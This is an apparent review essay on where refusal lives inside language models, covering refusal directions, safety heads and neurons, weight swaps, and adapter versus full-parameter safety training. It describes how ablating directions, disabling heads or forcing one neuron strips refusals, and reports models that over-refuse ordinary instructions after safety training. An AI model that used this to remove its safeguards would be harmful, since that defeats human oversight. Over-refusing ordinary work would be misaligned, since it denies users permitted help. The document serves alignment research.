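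Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose removal left the strength of the others unchanged at every layer. They found several, and removing any one of them weakened refusal far more than removing a random direction did, although directions found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the original single direction.

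This is consistent with the earlier result. If a model refuses only when several signals add up, removing one strong signal may prevent refusal even though the others remain. The new directions may also be less distinct than they seem, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised them all towards the same target answers, generated using the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may have limited the search.

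Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 types of refusal in three models, including refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, or were beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two types typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct. However, adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

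The types differed more when Joad and colleagues removed directions. In a pooled test, removing the direction for a single type reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's. For Qwen, it reversed up to 74%, but less than 10% for most types. Removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 types reversed between 70% and 87%, depending on the model. This result suggests that the types share a common core. They found the same pattern when they split the activations into finer features. A small set of features occurred across all types, and many others were specific to a topic or a style of refusal.

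Models may also use separate directions to recognise harm and to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction in the activations at the request and a refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal, but the model still represented the request as harmful. Cao and colleagues' classifiers suggested that benign fine-tuning has a similar effect.

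The number of directions that matter also depends on the model. In Nakamura's tests in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, removing the strongest direction alone stopped nearly all refusals in Gemma-2-9B. Getting the same result required removing roughly ten directions in Qwen-2.5-7B, and a larger group over a wider range of layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How many components can write to one direction

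A single direction can control refusal even when hundreds of components work together to produce it. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the strength of any direction r is a sum of contributions:

```
r · x = r · x₀ + r · h₁ + r · h₂ + … + r · hₙ
```

Here x is the activation at some point in the network, x₀ is the token's initial value, and h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs so far. The product r · h measures how much of an output lies along r.

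Suppose that 100 components each contribute 0.1 along the direction r on a harmful request, that nothing else contributes, and that the model refuses when the total exceeds 5. Removing one component lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, and the model still refuses. Removing r lowers the total to 0, and the model stops refusing. The direction is therefore necessary for refusal, even though no single component is. It is also sufficient, because adding 10 along r on a harmless request would make the model refuse even if none of the 100 components contributed.

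A model's final choice between two particular opening words must depend on a single direction in its final activation, however complicated the earlier computation. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying this activation by a list of weights for that token. Whether "I" (as in "I can't help with that") scores higher than "Sure" therefore depends only on the activation's component along the difference between their two lists.

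The refusal direction is thus evidence that refusal has a concentrated output, but we can infer little from it about how much of the network computes refusal. Nakamura makes the same point about low-rank shifts in activations, which can result from a distributed, non-linear computation. A concentrated change can also be spread across the network. Arditi and colleagues reproduced the removal of the direction by editing the weights instead of the activations. The edit to each matrix had rank one, but it had to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

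### Attention heads

Researchers looking for the mechanism often start with attention heads, because a model has only about a thousand of them. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported that disabling one head, about 0.006% of the model's weights, raised the attack success rate in Llama-2-7b-chat from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, another chat model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. They chose the head separately for each request in that experiment. Disabling the same head for all requests also raised the rate, to 72%.

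The size of the effect depends on how Zhou and colleagues disabled the head. The large effect appeared when the head kept producing output but gave equal attention to all the preceding text. Safety declined less when they shrank the head's output to almost nothing. If refusals simply needed the head's contribution, removing it should have been at least as damaging. The large effect may therefore come partly from the unusual signal that the altered head sends to later layers.

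Another null result supports this interpretation. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 "safety heads" from each of three models reversed at most one of the model's 39 to 50 refusals. Larger groups do seem to matter. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the outputs of up to 200 heads in four chat models. Harmful answers became much more common after a moderate number of heads were removed. Llama-3-8B, for example, began to comply after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. At around 200, the models' answers became very short or incoherent, so these groups of heads are not exclusive to safety.

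The studies also differ on where the heads are. Huang and colleagues found the most important ones mainly in the middle and upper layers. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) found them in the earlier layers of two models that process images and text, where disabling five heads raised the attack success rate by 59% and 67%. The studies used different models, but they also selected heads differently. Huang and colleagues ranked heads by how much of their output lies along the refusal direction, which favours heads that write the final decision over earlier heads that detect harm and pass the information on.

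### Neurons

The neurons in these studies are the internal units of an MLP. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of them is sufficient for safety. They put three models, each with about seven billion weights, through ordinary instruction training and then safety training, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed during safety training. They then ran each model as it was before safety training, while continually replacing the activations of its top 20,000 neurons with those from the safety-trained version. This restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score. The 20,000 neurons were 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect.

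The neurons overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but the two behaviours required different activation patterns. Chen and colleagues allowed safety training to change only the MLPs, so the experiment could not show whether unrestricted training would also alter the attention heads. The copied activations came from a complete safety-trained model, so the percentages may partly reflect the effects of its other neurons.

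Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, changed the activation of only one neuron in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. The models then answered 91.7% of harmful requests on average. The change lowered accuracy on MMLU by 8.8 points on average, but adjusting it to each request lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points and was almost as effective.

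"Sufficient" has a different meaning here, because the neuron is sufficient to turn refusals off but not to produce them. Kazemi and colleagues also forced the neuron's activation strongly in the opposite direction, often far outside its normal range, rather than just removing its contribution. A neuron pushed this hard could cancel a signal that many other components had built up, so the experiment does not show that refusals depend on that neuron in normal use. In Qwen3-14B, they found three neurons that could each turn refusals off in this way. Single coordinates of the residual stream were less effective, with the best reaching only 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and 39% in Qwen3-8B.

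Kazemi and colleagues also found that the same neurons already largely separated harmful from harmless requests in the base versions of four Qwen3 models. Safety training seems to have connected this existing signal to refusal, so a neuron's importance in the finished model is weak evidence that training changed it much.

### Middle layers

Swapping weights between models gives more direct evidence about the training update. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one was safety-trained. They copied selected weight matrices from the safety-trained model into the other. If the other model is the safety-trained model's parent, copying a matrix is the same as adding its ΔW, so the swap tests which parts of the update are sufficient for refusals.

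Each test set had 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The table shows how many of these the other model refused after the swap.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attention weights | MLP weights | Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

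The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that safety and general ability overlapped less in the MLPs. However, the MLPs in these models have more than four times as many weights as the attention heads, so their size may explain part of the advantage. The MLP weights also made the DeepSeek model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the attention weights made it refuse none.

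Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added trained blocks one at a time, choosing the one that helped most at each step. They selected layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, in models with 28 and 32 layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a related but only correlational pattern, in which activations for harmful and ordinary requests are similar in the early layers and begin to separate in the middle ones.

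Even so, a few layers were far from enough. Copying all the weights of five consecutive layers, whether the first, middle or last five, produced at most 11 refusals out of 30 in the DeepSeek model and at most one in the Llama model. The blocks also interacted. In five of the six searches, adding another trained block sometimes reduced the number of refusals, so the effects of individual blocks do not simply add up. Where safety behaviour sits may also depend on training, since Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) that the balance between attention heads and MLPs changed with the training method and the model.

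## Full-parameter and adapter-based safety training compared

An experiment could test whether low-rank safety updates cause shallow safety or are a symptom of it by varying the rank of the update while keeping the model's refusals the same. The closest published experiments train one copy of a model with an adapter and another with full-parameter training. The two updates differ greatly in rank, but also in how many weights can change and often in learning rate. The two copies also do not always learn the same behaviour.

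### Rank-1 adapters for reasoning models

Training a model to reason step by step often weakens its refusals. Further safety training can restore them, but it tends to make the model worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether adapters avoid this loss in three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. DeepSeek made these models by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model.

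The safety data paired each harmful request with a one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. After training, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the models 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test and had another model judge the answers. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems.

Full-parameter training made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters applied only to the MLPs made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model lost a little accuracy on programming and the 8B model on mathematics, while the 7B model improved across the tests. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful requests. None of the tests used jailbreak prompts.

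Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate for both methods, which is unusual in such comparisons. They trained the adapters for ten passes over the data and the full models for five, but they tested every model after each pass, so the result does not depend on a single stopping point.

The two methods still did not teach quite the same behaviour. According to Xue and Mirzasoleiman, the model with full-parameter training often refused programming problems unless the test software began the answer for it, so part of its lower score came from excessive refusal, not weaker reasoning. This matters for later robustness tests because a model that refuses more kinds of request might take longer to retrain, whatever the rank of its update.

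### How high a rank of 40 to 100 is

In the 14B model, the full-parameter update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call this high, and it is high compared with a rank-1 adapter, whose stable rank is 1. It is low compared with random matrices of the same shapes:

| Matrices in the 14B model | Shape | Stable rank of a random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Attention keys and values | 1,024 × 5,120 | about 490 |
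| Attention queries and outputs | 5,120 × 5,120 | about 1,280 |
| MLP matrices | 5,120 × 13,824 | about 1,980 |

Full-parameter refusal training also produces a concentrated update, with a stable rank 13 to 32 times lower than that of noise for the square matrices. But the update's strongest direction holds only 1% to 2.5% of its energy, while a rank-1 adapter has all of its energy in one direction. The experiment therefore compares a concentrated update with an extremely concentrated one. It also had no harmless control, so the stable ranks of 40 to 100 may not be specific to refusals.

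### Where an adapter needs to go

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also looked for the smallest adapter that would work in the 14B model. Among MLP adapters of different ranks, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and accuracy on mathematics and nearly the best on science questions.

The higher ranks may have been at a disadvantage because Xue and Mirzasoleiman list only one value of α, 16, which would make the scaling factor α/r 16 at rank 1 but only 4 at rank 4. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that on other tasks, high-rank adapters forgot more of a model's earlier abilities when α was fixed at 8 than when it increased with the rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiment is good evidence that rank 1 is enough, but weaker evidence that higher ranks are worse.

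The MLPs in these models have three matrices. The gate and up matrices each turn the activation into a longer list of numbers, the MLP combines the two lists entry by entry, and the down matrix shortens the result to the original length. Adapters on the up matrices alone worked about as well as adapters on all three, and better on programming. Adapters on the gate or down matrices alone worked less well. Adding adapters to the attention heads made little difference.

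The choice of layers mattered too. Rank-1 adapters on the up matrices of layers 17 to 32 did as well as adapters in all 48 layers on mathematics and science, and slightly worse on programming. Adapters on layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave a worse trade-off. Each adapter has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 trainable parameters, so the 16 middle layers needed only about 300,000 in a model with 14 billion weights.

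When Zong and colleagues copied all the weights of five consecutive layers from a safety-trained model, they restored few refusals. This is compatible with the adapter result, because the copied weights were trained together with the rest of the network, whereas the adapters were trained to produce refusals with every other weight frozen. A small part of a network can therefore be enough to produce refusals, even if ordinary training spreads that behavior more widely.

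### A linear model of the trade-off

To explain why adapters preserve reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a mathematical model that replaces the whole network with one matrix, W. The matrix starts out perfect at a base task, which stands for reasoning, and then learns a fine-tuning task, which stands for refusing. In each task, the right answer depends only on certain directions of the input (the signal), and everything else in the input is noise. If Θ is the matrix that performs a task perfectly, the average squared error of W on that task is

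```
L(W) = s² ‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ² ‖(I − P)W‖²
```

P keeps only the signal directions, and I − P keeps only the noise directions. s and σ are the strengths of the signal and the noise, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The s² term penalises wrong responses to the signal, and the σ² term penalises any response to the noise. The zero matrix has an error of C, which is the same for both tasks.

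The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- The signal directions of the two tasks are at right angles.
- Each task has some noise, but this noise is much weaker than the other task's signal.
- The strongest direction of the base task is not too much stronger than the weakest direction that refusals need. The permitted ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio of the fine-tuning task. Only the third theorem below uses this assumption.

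Under the first theorem, full-parameter training ends with no error on refusals but an error of at least C on the base task, which is as bad as always outputting zero. The directions that matter for reasoning are noise in the refusal task, so training gradually removes the model's every response to them.

The second theorem gives a limit on what an adapter of rank r can learn:

```
refusal error ≥ C (1 − r / D_refusal)
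```

D_refusal is the stable rank of the matrix that would produce perfect refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call this rank the task's intrinsic dimension. No single direction can hold more than 1/D_refusal of the matrix's energy, so a rank-r adapter can reproduce at most r/D_refusal of it. If D_refusal were 10, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 90% of the error.

The third theorem covers adapters with at least as many directions as refusals need. They learn to refuse almost perfectly, and the damage to the base task depends on the overshoot, Δ, which is the number of spare directions:

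```
base error ≤ C × Δ / D_base     (plus a negligible term)
```

An adapter uses its spare directions to cancel the strongest directions of the base task, because this reduces its response to noise. Each cancelled direction holds at most 1/D_base of the base task's energy.

If refusals need one direction and the adapter has rank 9, the overshoot is 8. The error on the base task is then at most 8/118.5, or about 7%, of C if the task has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5. If the intrinsic dimension is 15.5, the limit rises to about 52%. Both dimensions come from simulations by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, in which a wide range of ranks kept both errors low at 118.5, a narrow range did at 15.5, and no rank did at 1.2.

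In the linear model, full-parameter training changes W from Θ_base to Θ_refusal. The update, Θ_refusal − Θ_base, has a high rank because it deletes the base task, but the refusals themselves occupy the same few directions as they would with an adapter of the right rank. If real networks behave this way, full-parameter training does not spread refusals over more directions, so even the view that low-rank updates cause shallow safety gives no reason to expect these refusals to be harder to remove than those trained with an adapter.

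Real networks differ from the linear model, which forgets the base task completely only if training continues until the weights stop changing. If the noise is one hundredth as strong as the signal and the learning rate halves the error in the refusal weights at each step, then after 20 steps that error is about a millionth of its original size, while the base task's weights have shrunk by only 0.1%. In this case, stopping early would protect the base task as well as an adapter does. Real safety training also stops after a few passes, and the reasoning models lost only part of their ability.

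The assumption that the two tasks use separate directions is also doubtful. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and Wei and colleagues found that the weights most important for refusals also supported general ability. "Rank 1" describes the update to each matrix. An adapter on every MLP matrix of the 14B model makes 144 separate rank-1 changes, so its success does not show that one direction in the whole network was enough.

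### Results for chat models

The linear model implies that adapters should do less well when the ability to be preserved is simple. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without special training in reasoning, to refuse harmful requests, and checked its other abilities with three language-understanding tests. Adapters no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They attribute this to following instructions being less complex than reasoning and so having a lower intrinsic dimension. But they did not measure that dimension, and this model also has less than a quarter as many weights as their smallest reasoning model.

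Results for larger chat models count against this explanation. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. They compared full-parameter training on this safety data alone, full-parameter training on the same data mixed with 12,000 general instructions, and adapter training on the safety data alone. The table gives the attack success rate on the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak and three measures of ability, including MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, and MATH-500, which contains competition math problems.

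| | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full-parameter, safety data | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full-parameter, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| Adapter, safety data | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full-parameter, safety data | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
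| Full-parameter, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, safety data | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Full-parameter, safety data | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Full-parameter, mixed data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| Adapter, safety data | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

The adapters made all three models much safer with little loss of ability. The Qwen model's MT-Bench score barely changed, so an adapter can preserve a chat model's ability to follow instructions. The failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct may have more to do with that model's size or the training settings.

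Two of the models with full-parameter training scored below 10% on MMLU. Guessing among its four options would score about 25%, so lost knowledge alone cannot explain these results. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that these models often refused ordinary instructions. As with the reasoning models, full-parameter training led to broader refusals than adapter training did.

The methods also differed in how safe they made the models. Full-parameter training on safety data reduced the attack success rate to almost zero in every model, while two of the three adapter-trained models still answered 7% to 8% of the jailbreak prompts. The gap was wider with preference training (DPO). After DPO on safety data alone, the Qwen model had an attack success rate of 16% with full-parameter training and 29% with an adapter.

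The training settings also prevent a clean comparison of methods or ranks. The adapters used a learning rate ten times as high as full-parameter training did. Mou and colleagues chose these rates because high rates caused severe forgetting in full-parameter training and low rates made adapters learn slowly. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, reports that adapters are also more sensitive to the learning rate, so testing one rate per method cannot show each method's best performance. Mou and colleagues did not train an adapter on the mixed data, so only the runs on safety data allow a comparison with the same examples.

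Mou and colleagues got their best results with rank 16 in a 14B chat model, whereas rank 1 was enough for the 14B reasoning model in the other set of experiments. Mou and colleagues' training prompts contained 15 types of jailbreak, so the behaviour may have been harder to specify than refusing plain requests. In their smaller models, very large ranks weakened the gain in safety and very small ranks reduced ability slightly more. The effect of small ranks on ability is the opposite of what the linear model implies about spare directions, although the fixed α of 16 complicates this comparison too.

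### Do adapters avoid the directions a model already uses?

In these experiments, the adapters changed the weights more than full-parameter training did in most layers, so they can't be expected to do less damage on the grounds that their updates were smaller. This is not true of adapters in general. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, an adapter moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full-parameter training did. The adapter also left the model's embedding and output layers unchanged, while full-parameter training changed both.

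Mou and colleagues attribute the adapters' advantage to the direction of their weight updates rather than the size. For each weight matrix, they calculated the cosine similarity between the eight strongest input directions of the update and the eight strongest of the original weights. The highest values in each model were typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full-parameter training. They concluded that an adapter puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses, so the two do not interfere.

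The low value for adapters is weak evidence for this. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, and the largest of several thousand such values would be around 0.06. The adapters' directions therefore overlap with the model's strongest ones about as little as random directions would, and Altaf's test on Qwen3-0.6B showed that random updates can do great damage.

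Eight directions also cover only a small part of what a weight matrix does. A square matrix with full rank responds to every input direction, so no update can be at right angles to all of them. The value of 0.4 for full-parameter training is more informative because it is far above chance. It shows that this training altered the model's response to some of the inputs that already affected it most.

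The activations support a weaker version of the explanation. Adapters shifted activations less than full-parameter training did on ordinary requests, but more on jailbreak prompts. Adapter training thus seems to have produced a more selective response, which fits the finding that full-parameter training led to more unnecessary refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the role of overlap by removing the parts of a rank-4 adapter's update that lay along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. This reduced safety, so they scaled up the rest of the update to compensate. The best edited version improved the trade-off on mathematics and science, but results on programming were mixed. Penalising overlap during training made no clear difference. Overlap may therefore explain some of the lost reasoning, but probably not most of it.

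Mou and colleagues trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 on the same safety data, and each update used as many directions as its rank cap allowed. Far fewer directions can be enough to teach refusals, so the rank of a safety update partly reflects the limit set by the training method.

### New directions and forgetting

Research on other tasks shows more clearly how the two kinds of update differ. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training in Llama-2-7B and RoBERTa, a small language model that does not generate text. Full-parameter training mostly made small changes to existing directions. Adapters added strong new directions with little similarity to any existing one. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, they appeared with adapters of rank 256 but not with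 rank 2,048.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate how strong a new direction must be to stand out from a matrix's existing singular values and become an intruder. They compute this threshold for each matrix from its original weights. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full-parameter updates were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions by the participation ratio, and their strongest new directions were 100 to 200 times too weak to become intruders. An adapter puts a similar amount of energy into at most r directions, so it can cross the threshold more easily.

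Intruders cause forgetting even though they are, by definition, nearly at right angles to every original direction. This is evidence against the idea that updates at such angles are harmless. In the Llama model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 0.1%.

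Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of intruders from that of the update's size. They scaled up an adapter for Mistral-7B in only the layers above the threshold or only the layers below it, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the layers above the threshold and to 39 when they scaled those below it. How an update is distributed across layers can therefore matter far more than its size.

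Adapters usually cause less forgetting than full-parameter training, despite their intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues found this even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. In other experiments, adapters also learned less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that adapters of ordinary rank fell well short of full-parameter training on code and mathematics but better preserved performance on other tasks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for BERT, an older language model, trained on a series of tasks. Full-parameter training led to 19.9% average forgetting and 64.5% final accuracy, compared with 0.6% and 59.5% for adapters. Rank-1 adapters, however, taught refusals about as well as full-parameter training did.

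The advantage can also disappear. In RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters forgot more than full-parameter training when the learning rate was high, or when the model learned six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task. For one Mistral adapter, Xie and Alanwar cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 just by halving the learning rate. A low-rank update does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. The tenfold difference in learning rates between the methods of Mou and colleagues could also have had a large effect.

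### What happens when someone tries to remove the training

Most of these experiments measure how much safety a model gains and how much ability it keeps. But the cause and symptom explanations differ on how hard that safety is to remove afterwards. I know of no study that trains one model to refuse with full-parameter updates and another with adapters, then applies the same fine-tuning attack to both.

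The scaling experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues come closest to a removal test in which only the rank varies, although they did not test refusals. They trained RoBERTa with rank-1 and rank-8 adapters, which reached nearly the same accuracy, and then scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to a tenth of its original size. The table shows the change in accuracy on the task each adapter was trained for.

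| Task | Rank 1 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | −18.7% | −5.1% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | −8.6% | −3.3% |
| Whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER) | −11.1% | −5.6% |

The rank-8 adapters lost less on every task, as the cause reading would predict. A similar test on Llama-2-7B gave mixed results. When the strongest intruders kept 30% of their strength, accuracy on mathematics fell by 15.0% at rank 16, 5.8% at rank 64 and 0.1% at rank 256. For code, the losses were 1.6%, 5.0% and 4.3%, so the lowest rank lost least. Weakening one direction per matrix is also a narrow attack that favours updates with several directions, whereas further training can change all of them at once.

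The nearest comparison for refusals uses prompt attacks. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on about 11,500 safe responses to hostile prompts, plus some general instructions. They used full-parameter training, ordinary rank-16 adapters, and rank-16 adapters that started from directions associated with safe behaviour. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many simpler features. They tested the models with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

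| GCG attack success rate (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 32.6 | 34.0 | 31.1 |
| Full-parameter training | 21.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary adapter | 24.7 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Adapter with chosen starting directions | 15.7 | 13.1 | 14.0 |

Full-parameter training protected slightly better than ordinary adapters in all three models, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Changing the adapter's starting directions without raising its rank reduced the attack success rate by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In these models, the rank cap mattered less than how well the adapter learned to refuse. The adapters with chosen starting directions were already safer on ordinary harmful prompts. On the smallest model, 96.8% of their responses were safe, compared with 87.6% for the ordinary adapter.

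Xue and Mirzasoleiman report comparable safety from adapters and full-parameter training, although Wang and colleagues cite them for the claim that adapters are consistently worse at teaching safety. Wang and colleagues' own figures for harmful prompts similar to the training data are also close, with 89.2% and 87.6% safe responses on the smallest model and 92.2% and 92.4% on Gemma-2-9B. The adapters used a learning rate five times that of full-parameter training, so even the small differences under attack may not come from rank.

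A fine-tuning attack could give a different result, which would also depend on the attacker's training method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines backdoors, hidden responses that a model gives only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Full-parameter training erased existing backdoors more thoroughly than adapter training did, and low rank alone did not explain the difference. A fair test would therefore have to attack both safety-trained models with the same method.

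## The argument that concentration causes fragility

The case for the cause reading is an argument with five steps:

1. Safety training changes only a few directions or components of a model.
2. These directions or components carry the safe behaviour.
3. A small change can cancel whatever a few directions carry.
4. Fine-tuning attacks are cheap because they cancel these directions.
5. Spreading the safety update over more directions would therefore make refusals harder to remove.

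Each step needs its own evidence. An update could be concentrated, for example, even if fine-tuning attacks left its strongest directions alone.

### A small transformation for unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how a small update could produce refusals. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every input combined a task with some text. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a null token, which stood in for a refusal.

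Jain and colleagues then examined ΔW in the MLPs of the last two layers. Each rank-one piece of ΔW adds σ(v · x)u to the layer's response to an input x. Along a few input directions v, v · x was large for unsafe inputs but close to zero for safe ones, so the layer's response to safe inputs barely changed. The output directions u lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the original weights W could produce. Unsafe inputs therefore gained a new component, and their activations formed a separate cluster. A single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

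Some of this is expected by chance, because the matrices had more outputs than inputs, so even a random direction would lie largely outside the range of W. But updates from ordinary instruction training stayed much closer to that range, so the difference seems to come from safety training.

This mechanism also explains some jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks had activations similar to those of safe inputs, so v · x was small and the transformation hardly acted on them. This accounts for attacks through the prompt, which leave the weights intact, but not for why further training removes refusals. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so other parts of post-training may have produced the clusters.

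Later work partly supports this picture. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients of refusal examples, meaning the first weight changes that training on them would make, lie in a low-rank subspace. The gradient from one general refusal example pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from a whole batch. However, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found a related claim by Lee and colleagues (2024), that preference training works by weakening a few toxic vectors in the MLPs, to be incomplete.

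The main objection to the first step is that most of a real update's size lies outside its few strongest directions. In Altaf's instruction update, the strongest direction held only about 4% of the energy. Someone who thinks concentration causes fragility can reply that a few directions may produce most of an update's effect without making up most of its size.

### Six directions that restore refusals

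Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for that reply in *LoX*. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B on 22,500 to 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. Each version then answered at most one of 100 harmful requests. They rebuilt the weights by adding only the strongest directions of each ΔW to the original model. For the version with the most training, six directions per matrix were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. Three were enough for the other models they tested.

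These directions are a small part of the update, since the ten strongest in the same version held only about 15% of the energy. Most of the change was therefore unnecessary for refusing, so the first step of the argument is wrong about the whole update but may be right about the part that matters for refusing. As with rank-1 adapters, the directions are counted per matrix, so the 224 weight matrices in the layers of Llama-2-7B have more than 1,300 rank-one changes in total. These changes were sufficient for refusals, but the remaining directions might have been sufficient too.

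The strongest objection to the second step is that these directions also carry much besides safety. Ponkshe and colleagues further trained five safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the new update that lay along the strongest directions of the safety update. This preserved both kinds of learning better than keeping random directions did. If the directions were specific to safety, it should have preserved the harmful learning better than the mathematics.

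The reverse experiment used a training set that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the update along the strongest safety directions made the models less harmful, but no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced mathematics accuracy more. In comparisons of the strongest directions of different updates, harmful and safety training never had the largest overlap. For models trained only on safe responses, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics.

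This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding, because they found selectivity in the input directions, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues projected onto output directions. An update can respond almost only to unsafe requests and still write to output directions that the model also uses for mathematics. But Ponkshe and colleagues' result means that the strongest directions are not a separate safety module that an attacker could delete without harming the model's other abilities.

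### Why a small target should be hard to hit

Wei and colleagues removed under 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, which shows that a well-aimed change can be small. But concentrating an update does not shrink the change needed to cancel it completely. That change is −ΔW, which is as large as the update itself, whatever its rank. If an update has an energy of 100, the change that cancels it also has an energy of 100, whether one direction holds all of it or a hundred directions hold 1 each. Concentration only reduces the number of directions an attacker has to find.

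For someone who is not aiming at safety at all, concentration should make damage less likely. A theory of alignment collapse from 2026 starts from this puzzle. Suppose a model gives ideal safe answers as reliably as it can. If training then moves its weights by a small amount Δθ, the loss of safety is about

```
loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ
```

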